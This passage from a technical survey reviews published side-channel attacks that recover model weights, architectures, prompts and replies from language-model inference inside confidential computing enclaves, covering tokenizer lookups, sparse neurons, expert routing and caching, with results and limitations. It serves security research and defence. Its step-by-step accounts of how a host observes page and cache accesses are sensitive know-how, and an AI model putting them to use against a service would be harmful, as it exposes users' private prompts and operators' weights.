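The attack also depends on feeding the network arbitrary numbers, including very large ones. As Jo and colleagues note, a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers fixed in training, so a user can choose the tokens but not the numbers. Spielman and colleagues say that normalizing the inputs (rescaling them to a standard range) might block their fast search, in which case they would have to treat the first layer like a deeper one. Language models normalize repeatedly inside the network. Therefore, no layer of a language model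 has the favourable conditions of the insurance network's first layer. A typical language model also has dozens of layers, while the insurance network had three.

The experiment ran in an SGX enclave, whereas large language models usually run in confidential virtual machines, often with a GPU. Spielman and colleagues argue that their method should also apply to other TEEs, because researchers have demonstrated single-stepping and page tracking on AMD SEV and Intel TDX, but they did not test weight recovery on either. In a GPU service, the activation functions run on the GPU, so watching the CPU's pages does not reveal which path they take.

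The concern has some support, because language models use softmax, tanh and GELU, all of which can rely on the exponential function, and so contain the kind of code that leaked. Spielman and colleagues also argue that a more complex network is not inherently safer while the underlying flaw remains. That is a fair warning to developers, but the paper has no results for language models and leaves them to future work.

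### Architecture and identity

A model's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. An attacker can learn it much more easily than the weights. One reason is that the address formula above contains the number of inputs, *n*. Different types of layer also call different functions, and larger layers repeat their loops more often, so a program can reveal its model's architecture even if it hides every weight.

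Park and colleagues reconstructed model architectures from SGX enclaves with a timing attack, which measured how long each instruction took and did not rely on page accesses. They trained their tools on 300 randomly generated networks and tested them on 100 others, using three libraries.

| Library | Average share of the architecture recovered | Lowest result for one network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
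| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

The attack recovered the correct number of layers in every case. All the networks were small image-recognition models, and the attacker knew which library and version each one used. Park and colleagues compare seven earlier attacks, five of which also recovered architectures, though none of those five involved a TEE.

An architecture is useful to an attacker even without the weights. Park and colleagues used a model with the reconstructed architecture to make slightly altered images designed to fool a network. These images fooled one target network 57.8% of the time, compared with at most 34% for images made with other well-known architectures.

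The architecture of a language model is often public. Many services run a published model or a variant of one, so an attacker who recognizes the architecture may have identified the model and can then download the published weights. Any private training the operator has added stays secret. An attacker can also identify a model from stolen weights, as *GPUBreach* (2026) did with weights read from a shared GPU.

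### Large models in TEEs

No known experiment published through 2026 shows a host recovering the weights of a large language model from inside a TEE by watching page accesses. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies such attacks at Binghamton University, writes in an overview for the blog Computer Architecture Today that side channels in general have often revealed model architectures, but that none can "scalably and predictably recover model parameter information" for models with billions of weights.

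Rakin also distinguishes between recovering the exact weights and building a model that behaves like the original. HyperTheft attempted the second. AMD SEV encrypts memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and Yuan and colleagues assumed a host that can see when the ciphertext at an address stays the same. They trained a neural network to turn these observations into weights for a substitute model. In telling two categories of small photographs apart, the substitutes for standard image networks were right 77 to 83% of the time, compared with 90 to 95% for the originals and 50% for guessing.

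These were again small models. Yuan and colleagues also tested a larger one, a vision transformer (a relative of language models that processes images), but they put only certain layers in the TEE and generated weights only for those. They also simulated some of their observations, because the tool they needed did not yet work with the current AMD software. Their attack uses a different channel, which depends on how the hardware encrypts memory, so a program that always accessed the same pages in the same order would still be exposed.

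Several recent attacks on the weights of large language models involve a TEE, but they target designs that keep most of the computation outside it. To save time, the TEE in these designs disguises the weights mathematically, sends them to an ordinary GPU for multiplication, and then corrects the result. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that the device's owner can observe everything on the GPU, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the disguise.

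Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke one type of disguise that reuses secret values. They recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and extended the attack to models with 405 billion parameters. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) report attacks on other disguises. None of these attacks requires observing page accesses, because the attacker already has the disguised weights. The attacks are strong evidence against giving disguised weights to an untrusted GPU, but they provide little evidence about services that keep the weights inside a TEE throughout.

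The lack of a result for large models inside a TEE is only moderately reassuring, because few researchers have looked for one. Forough and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically studied side channels specific to several central parts of language models in TEEs. These parts include the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, and the stored intermediate results that the model reuses from one token to the next.

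## Experiments on recovering prompts from the tokenizer

Prompts are much easier to recover than weights, because the user's text directly determines which addresses the tokenizer reads. In *TDXRay* (May 2026), Hornetz and colleagues used this to read prompts from a confidential virtual machine on real Intel hardware. They needed to observe only one tokenization of each prompt. They used page accesses to find roughly where each lookup took place, and the processor's caches to locate it more precisely.

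### How the host observes pages on TDX

On TDX, the host cannot edit the page table for private memory, but it can have the TDX Module make a page temporarily inaccessible. The Module allows this because an operator who moves a page, or migrates a running guest to another server, must be sure the guest isn't using the page in the meantime.

When the guest touches such a page, the host learns the page's guest-physical address, restores the page and lets the guest continue. The host keeps the other pages of interest inaccessible, so it obtains an ordered list of the pages the guest uses. It can do this for blocks of 2 MiB or for single 4 KiB pages, so it can search a large memory block by block before examining a small part of it page by page. Hornetz and colleagues point out that TDX has no setting that turns these requests off, although many guests never need them.

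Google had foreseen the leak three years earlier. For *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) examined TDX for nine months with Intel's cooperation, before its general release. They confirmed ten security issues, which Intel fixed. They also listed several "access oracles", ways for the host to learn about a guest's memory use without reading the memory. The first on the list was inaccessible pages. In their example, a program processes a secret key bit by bit and runs different lines of code for a 0 and a 1. If those lines are on different pages, the host can work out the key from the page faults, much as it could with EdDSA on SGX.

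The reviewers had no TDX machine to test this on, but they concluded that the host might be able to monitor part of a guest's activity and that the guest's software had to protect itself. The leak that Hornetz and colleagues used was therefore a known property of the design. Their contribution was to show that it works on real processors and exposes an application people use.

According to Aktas and colleagues, the TDX Module refuses to resume a guest that keeps faulting at the same address until the host has restored the page. This check hinders attacks that force the guest to retry one instruction many times. It did not stop Hornetz and colleagues, because their method restores each page before the guest continues.

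Hornetz and colleagues used the caches to get finer detail. A host that tries to read a guest's private memory gets a fixed, meaningless value. But the processor handles the attempt differently if the guest has recently used that cache line, and the host can detect the difference. They found three ways to detect it, and all three generations of Intel server processor they tested were affected. In a standard test against an old implementation of the AES cipher, two of the methods recovered part of a key byte in all 1,000 attempts, each in less than a fifth of a second. These two methods had almost no noise, which is unusual for cache attacks.

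### Single-stepping on TDX

The experiments on weights in SGX relied on single-stepping, which Intel had tried to prevent on TDX from the start. After each interruption, the TDX Module checks whether the guest has completed at least two instructions or enough time has passed since it last started running. If neither is true, the Module treats the interruption as a possible attack and lets the guest run a small random number of instructions before the host regains control.

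In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) got around this defence in two ways. The Module measured time with a clock that runs at a constant rate even when the processor core runs slowly, so a host that slowed the core enough could interrupt the guest after every instruction and still pass the check. The defence's response to a suspected attack also left traces in the cache that let the host count the guest's instructions. Both weaknesses were enough to recover private signing keys from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL.

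Intel corrected the time check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module and rated the problem 2.5 out of 10 for severity in its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024). It did not fix the instruction counting, which it considers outside the purpose of the defence. The libraries' maintainers repaired their own code.

The repaired defence relied on random numbers that the host should not have been able to predict, and it lasted less than a year. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) recovered the state of the random-number generator by running their own guest. They could then single-step a victim with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than an attacker could do with no defence in place. In August, Intel (2025) issued an advisory about a predictable seed in the TDX firmware's random-number generator, which may be the same flaw. Google cites both studies in a later review of TDX 1.5.

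Hornetz and colleagues did not use single-stepping, partly because Intel had announced a fix and partly because the new method is slow, taking about 3.7 milliseconds per step. Tokenizing a short question under observation took 62 milliseconds with one of their models, enough time to single-step through only about 17 instructions. At the same rate, the roughly 4 million measurements that Park and colleagues made in each run on SGX would take about four hours. Page and cache observations are much faster, so they are the more realistic threat to a service that has to answer users promptly.

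### Why a tokenizer's lookups reveal the text

The experiments used llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Its tokenizer stores the vocabulary in a hash table. To look up a piece of text, the tokenizer computes a number from it that selects one of many lists, then checks that list entry by entry until it finds the piece. In an example from *TDXRay*, a lookup of "Hello" passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at "Hello". A host that knows where each entry is in memory, and can see where the lookup stopped, knows which piece of text the tokenizer looked up.

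Page numbers narrow down which token was looked up, but not far enough to identify it. Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens, and their entries are spread over 2,175 pages, or about 59 to a page. Identifying one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and the page supplies log₂ 2,175 ≈ 11 of them, leaving 6 bits to distinguish between the tokens on that page. When a lookup passes through entries on several pages, the order of the pages gives further clues, but a lookup that stops at the first entry gives none.

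A page has 64 cache lines, so 59 tokens amount to about one per line, which is why the cache observations helped so much. Some ambiguity remained where a line covered parts of two entries. Hornetz and colleagues could often resolve it by working out which list the tokenizer was going through, because the method of computing the number is public. For the shortest lookups, they used a rule of thumb that was usually right.

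The trace also contains much text that the user never wrote. While merging fragments into tokens, the tokenizer tries many combinations that are not in the vocabulary. Each failed lookup runs to the end of its list, so the host mistakes the last entry for a match. The prompt still appears in the trace because the tokenizer looks up the final pieces after merging to get their numbers. For a test prompt that began "Please reverse", the trace first showed fragments such as "Pl", "le" and "ea", and later the complete prompt in one uninterrupted stretch. Long prompts produce one such stretch per line or sentence.

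### Recovered questions and card numbers

Hornetz and colleagues took 500 one-sentence questions at random from a public collection and had the victim process each of them once. They joined the recovered fragments into a single string and asked a small commercial language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out the original question. They then gave each result a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

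The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose the user asks "Can I take aspirin daily?", which has 25 characters including spaces, and the host recovers "Can I take aspirin?". Six characters are missing, so the score is 1 − 6/25, or 76%. If the host recovers "Can I take aspirin dairy?" instead, one character is wrong and the score is 96%. The score measures spelling and is a poor guide to whether the attacker recovered the part that mattered.

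In a second experiment, the researchers generated 500 fictitious customer profiles, each with a name, home address, email address, US Social Security number and credit card. They submitted each profile as a prompt and counted an item as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the trace, without help from a language model.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
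| Questions: average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions: recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions: similarity below 50%, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Questions: average time to tokenize under observation | 62 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles: Social Security number recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles: card number, expiry date and security code all recovered exactly | 79.2% | 93.6% |

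The delays are too short for a person to notice, unlike those in the first attacks on SGX.

The profiles are the stronger evidence. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), a related study of AMD processors, argues that an attack on personal data should be judged by how much it improves on what the attacker could already have guessed. Ordinary questions are fairly predictable, and the language model that cleaned up the traces may have filled in some gaps with plausible words. But nobody can guess a random 16-digit card number, so an exact match must have come from the trace.

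Long items are also less likely to match exactly. If each token had a 99% chance of being recovered correctly, a string of 10 tokens would be intact about 90% of the time and a string of 30 tokens only about 74%. Home addresses accordingly did worse than expiry dates. Many of the failures were trivial, such as "Ave/" in place of "Ave.", so Hornetz and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. That is reasonable for addresses, but a card number with one wrong digit would be useless to a thief even though it would still score 94% for similarity.

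### What the attacker needs

The results in the table assume that the host already knows where every token's entry is in the guest's memory. The host finds these locations in a separate stage, which Hornetz and colleagues tested only with Llama 3.2. It studies a copy of the tokenizer program, then sends its own prompts to the service and watches which pages the guest accesses. Entries keep their positions within a page, so locating one token's entry also locates the others on that page, and the host doesn't have to find all 128,256 entries one at a time.

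This stage took about 10 seconds for each of the 2,175 pages, or six hours in total, and required about 4,000 prompts. It was almost 100% accurate, but the service ran about ten times slower than normal while it was under way. The result remains valid until the tokenizer program restarts, so it might allow weeks of eavesdropping if the service is stable but be of little use if it restarts every hour. Hornetz and colleagues also describe ways to complete this stage with roughly 120 longer prompts.

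The attacker must therefore be able to submit prompts, which a cloud operator can usually do by signing up as a customer of the service it hosts. The attacker must also know the tokenizer's vocabulary, but not the model's weights. Companies that adapt a public model generally keep its vocabulary, so encrypting the adapted weights does not prevent the attack. A secret vocabulary built from scratch would defeat the published attack, but Hornetz and colleagues consider this rare.

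The test system was simpler than a commercial service. The guest had a single virtual processor and 8 GB of memory, and ran a purpose-built program that accepted prompts over a network. Both models were small, with about a billion parameters each. Their size hardly matters, since the tokenizer does the same work whatever model follows it. The single processor is a more serious limitation. A busy service tokenizes text for many users at once on many cores, so their lookups would overlap in the host's record. The experiment does not show how well the host could separate one user's lookups from another's.

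Hornetz and colleagues did not test other tokenizer programs. They expect most to leak similarly, because these programs also look up pieces of text in a table in memory, usually in order. But how much a cache line reveals depends on the details of the table, so each program would need its own analysis.

### Moving the model to a GPU

The experiment ran both the model and the tokenizer on the CPU, whereas large commercial services run the model on GPUs. Hornetz and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because the host sees the lookups that produce the token numbers before those numbers are sent to the GPU. The attack needs no access to the GPU or to memory shared with it.

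They did not run the attack on a GPU service, but the argument is convincing as long as the tokenizer stays on the CPU, as it normally does. A GPU service is likely to use different serving software from llama.cpp and to handle many more requests at once. These differences could make the attack harder, but they are unrelated to the GPU's own protection.

The same reasoning suggests that a defence belongs in the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues propose an oblivious lookup table, and Lee and colleagues have since built an oblivious tokenizer in response to the attack.

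### Attacks through caches alone

Other researchers have recovered text from language models without controlling the host. In their experiments, an unprivileged program runs on the same computer as the model and monitors the caches the two share. None of these attacks uses page faults or targets a model running in a TEE.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, targeted the embedding lookup, the model's first step, which replaces each token number with a row from a large table of learned numbers. The address of the row reveals the token. Since the model takes its own output as input, the lookup exposes both the prompt and the reply. The attack recovered replies more accurately than prompts, because the model produces a reply one token at a time, in order, but processes the tokens of a prompt together, so the attacker sees them jumbled. Gao and colleagues trained a language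 model to reorder the prompt tokens, using the recovered reply as context.

In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) targeted the last step, in which the CPU turns token numbers back into text. Their program has to run on the same processor core as the victim and must first learn what trace each token's lookup leaves. This took either about 250 specially written queries over six minutes or about 7,650 ordinary-looking ones over three hours. Because the traces are faint and ambiguous, Weiss and colleagues also trained a language model to turn sequences of them into likely text.

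| Study | Attacker | Step observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Host of a confidential virtual machine | Tokenization | Prompts: 91.5 to 94.2% average similarity |
| Gao and colleagues | Ordinary program on the same computer | Embedding lookup | Replies: 94.8% average similarity; prompts: 82.7% |
| Weiss and colleagues | Ordinary program on the same core | Detokenization | Complete prose replies: 57 to 93% judged equivalent in controlled tests; openings of replies: 30% in a live test |

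The last row uses a looser standard than the others. Weiss and colleagues asked a language model whether the recovered text meant the same as the original, and the model could accept inaccurate text. In one example, the original reply said that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share symptoms such as fatigue. The recovered version attributed those symptoms to "Cyanobacteria and fungi", and the model counted it as a success. The controlled tests also matched recorded traces to existing texts instead of observing a running model. In the live test, on the AI agent OpenClaw, the success rate for the openings of replies was about half that of the comparable controlled test.

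Both attacks require the attacker to share memory with the victim. Gao and colleagues' attack requires sharing the model file, and the embedding lookup must run on the CPU. Weiss and colleagues say the lookup often does not run there when the whole model fits on a GPU. Their own attack requires sharing only the tokenizer's program code, which ordinary operating systems allow by default. A confidential virtual machine does not share its private memory with outside programs, so neither attack, as published, works against one.

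These results are still relevant because they show that tokenization is not the only step whose memory accesses depend on the text. The detokenization result matters most for GPU services, which also run this step on the CPU. It partly supports Hornetz and colleagues' expectation that detokenization would leak replies on TDX. In llama.cpp, each entry in the detokenizer's list is 40 bytes, so a 64-byte cache line covers parts of only two or three entries. Weiss and colleagues showed that the lookups differ enough to reveal text, but no one has tested whether a host can observe them inside a confidential virtual machine.

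### Results on AMD processors

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can directly make a guest's pages inaccessible, and *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that it can also single-step the guest reliably. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *TDXRay*, recorded page and cache accesses from SEV-SNP guests at about the same time. One of their targets works much like a tokenizer, though they did not test a language model.

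That target was a lookup service from Project Oak, Google's platform for confidential applications. A user asks for the value stored under a key, and the operator should not learn which key it was. Zhang and colleagues filled the service with 1,000 keys and could tell individual lookups apart by the pages and cache lines the program accessed. A tokenizer's vocabulary is also a key-value table, with pieces of text as the keys. A tokenizer that leaks on Intel's processors would therefore probably leak on AMD's too, although none of these studies has recovered a prompt from an AMD guest.

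In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only the number of pages a program touched to tell whether a victim had submitted a particular web address. The program collects addresses from many users and is supposed to publish only the common ones. The attacker submits 99 copies of one address and waits for the victim's. If the victim's address is different, the program has two entries to process instead of one, so it touches more pages. In a simplified version of the program, the host could tell the two cases apart every time, without needing to know which entry the program was reading.

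Zhang and colleagues also examined two ways of hiding lookups: reading the whole table every time, and using an oblivious data structure that the messaging service Signal developed for SGX. They scored the attacker from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). With page accesses alone, the attacker scored 0.03 against either method. But the AMD processors they used encrypt memory in a way that lets a host see whether the contents at an address have changed, the same weakness that HyperTheft exploited. When they added this information, the score rose to 0.80 against reading the whole table and 0.32 against Signal's structure. They stress that this is not a flaw in Signal's own service, since SGX does not leak in the same way.

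AMD plans to close that leak by hiding the encrypted memory from the host on its newer processors. But Zhang and colleagues report that page and cache observations remain possible on Intel's, AMD's and Arm's confidential virtual machines, and that all three companies leave protection against them to software developers. In its reply, a notice titled *SNPeek*, AMD classes the techniques as already known.

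## Experiments on recovering prompts from models that skip inactive weights

The attack on the tokenizer relied on the processor's caches as well as page accesses, and it recovered only prompts. In August 2026, Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and replies from an Intel TDX guest without observing the caches. They targeted the model itself, running in a program that saves time by reading only the weights that affect the answer. A program that reads every weight for every token does not have this leak.

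### Why some programs skip weights

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a part called the feed-forward network. In Llama-2-7b, this part takes a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the current token, expands it to 11,008 numbers, and reduces it to 4,096 again. Each of the 11,008 numbers is the output of one neuron. To calculate the final list, the program multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's own list of 4,096 weights and adds up the results:

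*y* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ

Here *a*₁ is the output of the first neuron and *v*₁ is its list of weights. If *a*₁ is zero, their product is zero, so the program can skip *v*₁ without changing the answer.

A model has activation sparsity when many of these outputs are zero. This is common in models that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Jo and colleagues found that, in the models they measured with ReLU or a close variant, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model. They cite earlier work in which skipping the inactive neurons reduced one model's computation by 32%, and other work that made inference up to twice as fast.

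Llama 2 and Gemma use activation functions other than ReLU that rarely output exactly zero. Developers can still make these models sparse by switching to ReLU and training them further, or by treating small outputs as zero (thresholding).

A program that skips inactive weights poses a privacy problem because different tokens activate different neurons, so the weights it reads depend on the text.

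### Why page-sized observations are enough

In the tokenizer experiment, about 59 vocabulary entries shared each page, so the host needed the caches to tell them apart. A neuron's weights take up much more space than a vocabulary entry. In Llama-2-7b, each neuron has 4,096 weights of 2 bytes in the matrix that the host monitors, and these 8,192 bytes fill exactly two pages. If the program reads either page, the neuron is active.

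The weights do not have to start at a page boundary, because any 8 KiB stretch contains at least one whole page that no other neuron shares. Gemma-7b has shorter lists of 3,072 weights, but each still fills a page and a half.

Larger models usually have longer lists, so page-sized observations would hide even less. Compressing the weights would hide more, because at 4 bits per weight, a neuron in Llama-2-7b would take up 2 KiB and share its page with another neuron. Jo and colleagues report results only for 16-bit weights.

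### From active neurons to words

For each token, the host learns whether each monitored neuron was on or off. Fifteen neurons have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, just more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. But fifteen would be enough only if every token had its own pattern, and most neurons are less informative than that. A neuron that is active for a share *p* of tokens supplies at most this many bits:

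−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A neuron that is active for half of all tokens provides at most one bit of information about each token. In OPT-6.7b, the sparsest of the models, the average neuron is active for only about 1.5% of tokens and provides at most 0.11 bits. A hundred such neurons would provide at most 11 bits, but identifying one of OPT's 50,272 tokens takes 15.6 bits.

Jo and colleagues therefore chose neurons whose combined patterns best distinguished tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. All of these neurons were in the first layer, which reflects the current token most directly. On OPT-6.7b, the attack recovered nearly the whole prompt with 100 neurons chosen this way, compared with almost none of it with 100 picked at random.

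Some tokens still produce the same pattern. To choose between them, the attacker runs a copy of the model on the text recovered so far and takes the most likely next token that fits the pattern. Xu and colleagues used a statistical model of English in much the same way in their attack on the spell checker.

This method tends to produce errors that look plausible. In one example, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and in another, "November 2227" became "September 2227". Both come from tests that monitored 40 or fewer neurons. In the second, the attack correctly recovered the model's reply, which gave the month as November, so an attacker could notice the error. The first contains no such contradiction. After an error, the attack usually recovered the following tokens correctly.

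### Accuracy and slowdown

The experiment used PowerInfer, a program built on llama.cpp that skips inactive neurons. Jo and colleagues ran it in a TDX guest with 16 virtual processors and tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They took 100 prompts at random from each of five collections: airline reviews, medical texts, court cases, and two synthetic sets of sensitive prompts.

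They measured accuracy with BLEU, a standard score for comparing two texts. In its usual form, BLEU calculates what fraction of the recovered single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four also appear in the original, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions. Suppose the host recovers a 50-token text with one wrong token in the middle. Then 49 of 50 single tokens match, 47 of 49 pairs, 45 of 48 triples and 43 of 47 runs of four:

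BLEU = (49/50 × 47/49 × 45/48 × 43/47)^¼ ≈ 0.95

With 100 monitored neurons, the BLEU score was above 0.95 for every model and every collection, which corresponds to at most about one isolated error per 50 tokens. Four of the models came close to a perfect score with 30 neurons, while OPT-6.7b needed at least 80. Like the similarity score in the tokenizer experiment, BLEU does not distinguish an error in a minor word such as "a" from an error in a diagnosis.

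Monitoring up to 100 neurons slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user is unlikely to notice. Jo and colleagues measured this only on the airline reviews, with the model generating 30 tokens for each prompt. Monitoring the whole first layer slowed inference by 33% to 114%, so the attack had to monitor only a few neurons to stay hidden. For Gemma-7b, this reduced page faults per token from about 12,320 to 82.

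The attack also avoids single-stepping, so Intel's defence against single-stepping does not stop it. It uses the same page-blocking requests that Hornetz and colleagues used on TDX.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the base model's weights to predict which neurons each token activates and to rank the likely next tokens. Hornetz and colleagues sent prompts to the service to locate the vocabulary entries, but the attacker here does not need to send any. The host works out where the weights are by watching the guest load the model from a disk that the host controls.

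Many operators adapt a public model with private training, so Jo and colleagues tested whether that would protect the prompts. They adapted each model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The attacker did not have the additional weights. Recovery remained accurate but required more neurons. The training was fairly light, used news headlines, and changed only the attention part of each layer. Heavier training that also changed the feed-forward weights might make the attacker's copy of the public model less useful.

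In another test, they assumed that a GPU handled half the neurons. Some programs keep the most frequently active neurons on the GPU and leave the rest to the CPU, where the host can observe them. The table gives BLEU scores for both tests, which used only the airline reviews.

| Model | Source of the sparsity | With private fine-tuning | With half the neurons on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | ReLU | 0.91 (400 neurons) | 0.03 (400 neurons) |
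| Nemotron-3-8B | Squared ReLU | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 0.90 (400 neurons) |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | Converted to ReLU after training | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 1.00 (50 neurons) |
| Llama-2-7b | Thresholding | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 1.00 (50 neurons) |
| Gemma-7b | Thresholding | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 1.00 (50 neurons) |

Jo and colleagues conclude that moving half the work to a GPU does not protect most models. Their results are less worrying than that suggests, because the attack failed on OPT-6.7b, the model that best fits this arrangement. Jo and colleagues themselves say that using the CPU makes most sense for models like OPT, because so few of their neurons are active. In OPT-6.7b, the informative neurons were mostly the frequently active ones, which had moved to the GPU, where the host could not observe them. The three models with perfect scores are the least sparse,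 so even their less active neurons switch on often enough to be informative.

The researchers also added the sparsity in Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b themselves, by modifying PowerInfer to treat the smaller half of each layer's outputs as zero. These models do not behave that way by default, so the results show what would leak if an operator made the same change.

The experiment also assumes that each user has their own confidential virtual machine. The host therefore never had to separate one user's tokens from another's, which it would have to do in a busy shared service.

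Some of the paper's wider claims are untested conjectures. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could learn the activation patterns by sending prompts, or could first identify or copy the model by other means. They also expect that caches or the wires between processor and memory could reveal the same patterns.

### Reading sparsity from encrypted memory

On some AMD processors, the zeros can leak even if the program reads every weight. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the repeating ciphertexts of AMD SEV-SNP, as HyperTheft did. A host that has learned the ciphertext of a zero at an address can recognize it when it appears there again. The attack uses page accesses only to find the relevant memory.

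ReLU fills part of the model's memory with zeros in a pattern that depends on the text. The host sees this pattern only in 16-byte blocks of four neuron outputs, so it can tell only whether all four are zero. Yan and colleagues tested how much this reveals, using a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 converted to ReLU. Every prompt asked for the latitude and longitude of a place, and the attacker tried to identify the place.

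A simple statistical model, trained on about 32,000 place names and tested on 7,917 others, explained about 80% of the variation in the places' coordinates (an *R*² of 0.80), compared with about 90% in earlier work that used a model's full internal state. The estimates usually put a place on the right continent, but did not recover its name or any other text.

This result is weaker evidence than the TDX result because Yan and colleagues simulated the host's view by recording the neuron outputs directly and grouping them in fours. They used the underlying method on a real AMD processor, but against other programs, including one that handles medical scans.

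The two leaks need different fixes. A program that stopped skipping weights would no longer reveal its active neurons through page accesses, but it would still write the zeros to memory. TDX blocks the leak through those zeros by preventing the host from reading encrypted memory. AMD offers similar protection from its fifth generation of server processors, but when Yan and colleagues surveyed Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025, none offered it to customers.

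### How common such serving is

None of these studies estimates how many services skip inactive neurons, but the available signs suggest few large ones do. PowerInfer's developers presented it as a way to run models on a consumer-grade graphics card. The models in the experiment date from 2022 to 2024, and only OPT and Nemotron came with the necessary sparsity. A commercial service that keeps the whole model on GPUs would also hide these accesses from the CPU.

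Jo and colleagues point out that CPU-only inference in a TEE can cost less than a protected GPU for moderate workloads, and that many programs already leave sparse computation to the CPU, though the programs they cite are research systems. Their finding matters most to people who run a modest model in a rented confidential virtual machine and want to make it faster.

As of late 2026, other ways of skipping work are much more common. The most important is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides the feed-forward part of a layer into separate networks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router chooses a few experts to run. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5, Mixtral, Grok-1, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that use this design.

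### Leaks from the choice of experts

The router's choices depend on the text, just as the set of active neurons does. Ding and colleagues observed these choices from an ordinary program running on the same computer as the model, with no TEE involved. Their main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each layer and uses six for each token.

The model processes the tokens of a prompt together, so the attacker could see only how many tokens each expert received. From these counts, the attacker could identify which of 116 illnesses a short, form-like health record mentioned, with 99.8% accuracy on both a CPU and a GPU. This figure, which the paper's abstract highlights, applies only to prompts that follow a known template. For freely worded prompts, accuracy was 57% to 69%, even with a perfect record of the router's choices.

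Replies leaked more, because the model generates them one token at a time. Ding and colleagues recovered 92.8% of reply tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU with tools trained on similar text. When they trained the tools on text about a different subject, accuracy fell to between 68% and 86%, again using a perfect record.

The complete set of expert choices can carry far more information than an attacker needs to identify a token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 from 32, so one layer's choice carries up to 15.1 bits and all 24 layers carry up to 363 bits. Some choices are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes only 17.6 bits.

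Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91.2% of tokens exactly in passages of 32 tokens. When they looked at each token's choices separately, they recovered only 63.1%, so much of the accuracy came from the surrounding text. They assumed that the attacker already had the choices from every layer, and they did not try to capture those choices themselves.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) reports that, on Intel processors, timing the built-in matrix multiplication unit can reveal which experts a model used. The attack identified with 100% accuracy which of two experts a small test model had used, but the experts differed in size, which made them easier to tell apart.

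None of these three experiments tested whether the host of a confidential virtual machine could see the router's choices through page accesses. The host probably could if the experts run on the CPU. Each expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 8.65 million weights, which fill thousands of pages, so the host could tell which expert the program read from the pages it accessed.

Some forms of routing leak information even to an attacker who cannot observe memory. A service often processes several users' requests together in a batch, and in one design each expert chooses which of the batch's tokens to accept. One user's text can then affect the answers that another user receives. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker whose requests are in the same batch as another user's could use this effect to extract that user's prompt. A TEE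 does not prevent this, because the leak is in the service's own answers.

### Attention, caching and speculation

Long prompts have also encouraged developers to reduce computation in the attention mechanism. With sparse attention, the model relates each token only to the earlier ones that seem most relevant, so it reads only part of its stored intermediate results. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving programs such as SGLang and vLLM increasingly use this method.

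In one experiment, an ordinary program shared a GPU with the model and observed which pages of the stored results the model used. The program identified attributes of the user's question, such as an illness or an age group, with 90.9% accuracy on average, and recovered 87.3% of reply tokens. The attacker knew the fixed instructions that preceded every question, and chose reply tokens from a list prepared for the task instead of the whole vocabulary. The GPU was not in a protected mode.

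Caching can also reveal prompts, because many services keep the intermediate results of one request and reuse them when another begins with the same text. The reply to the second request then starts sooner. Chen and colleagues list several attacks in which a user sends guesses and measures how soon each reply starts to find out what someone else has asked. Jo and colleagues note that these attacks require access to the same service, so they do not work when each user has a separate one.

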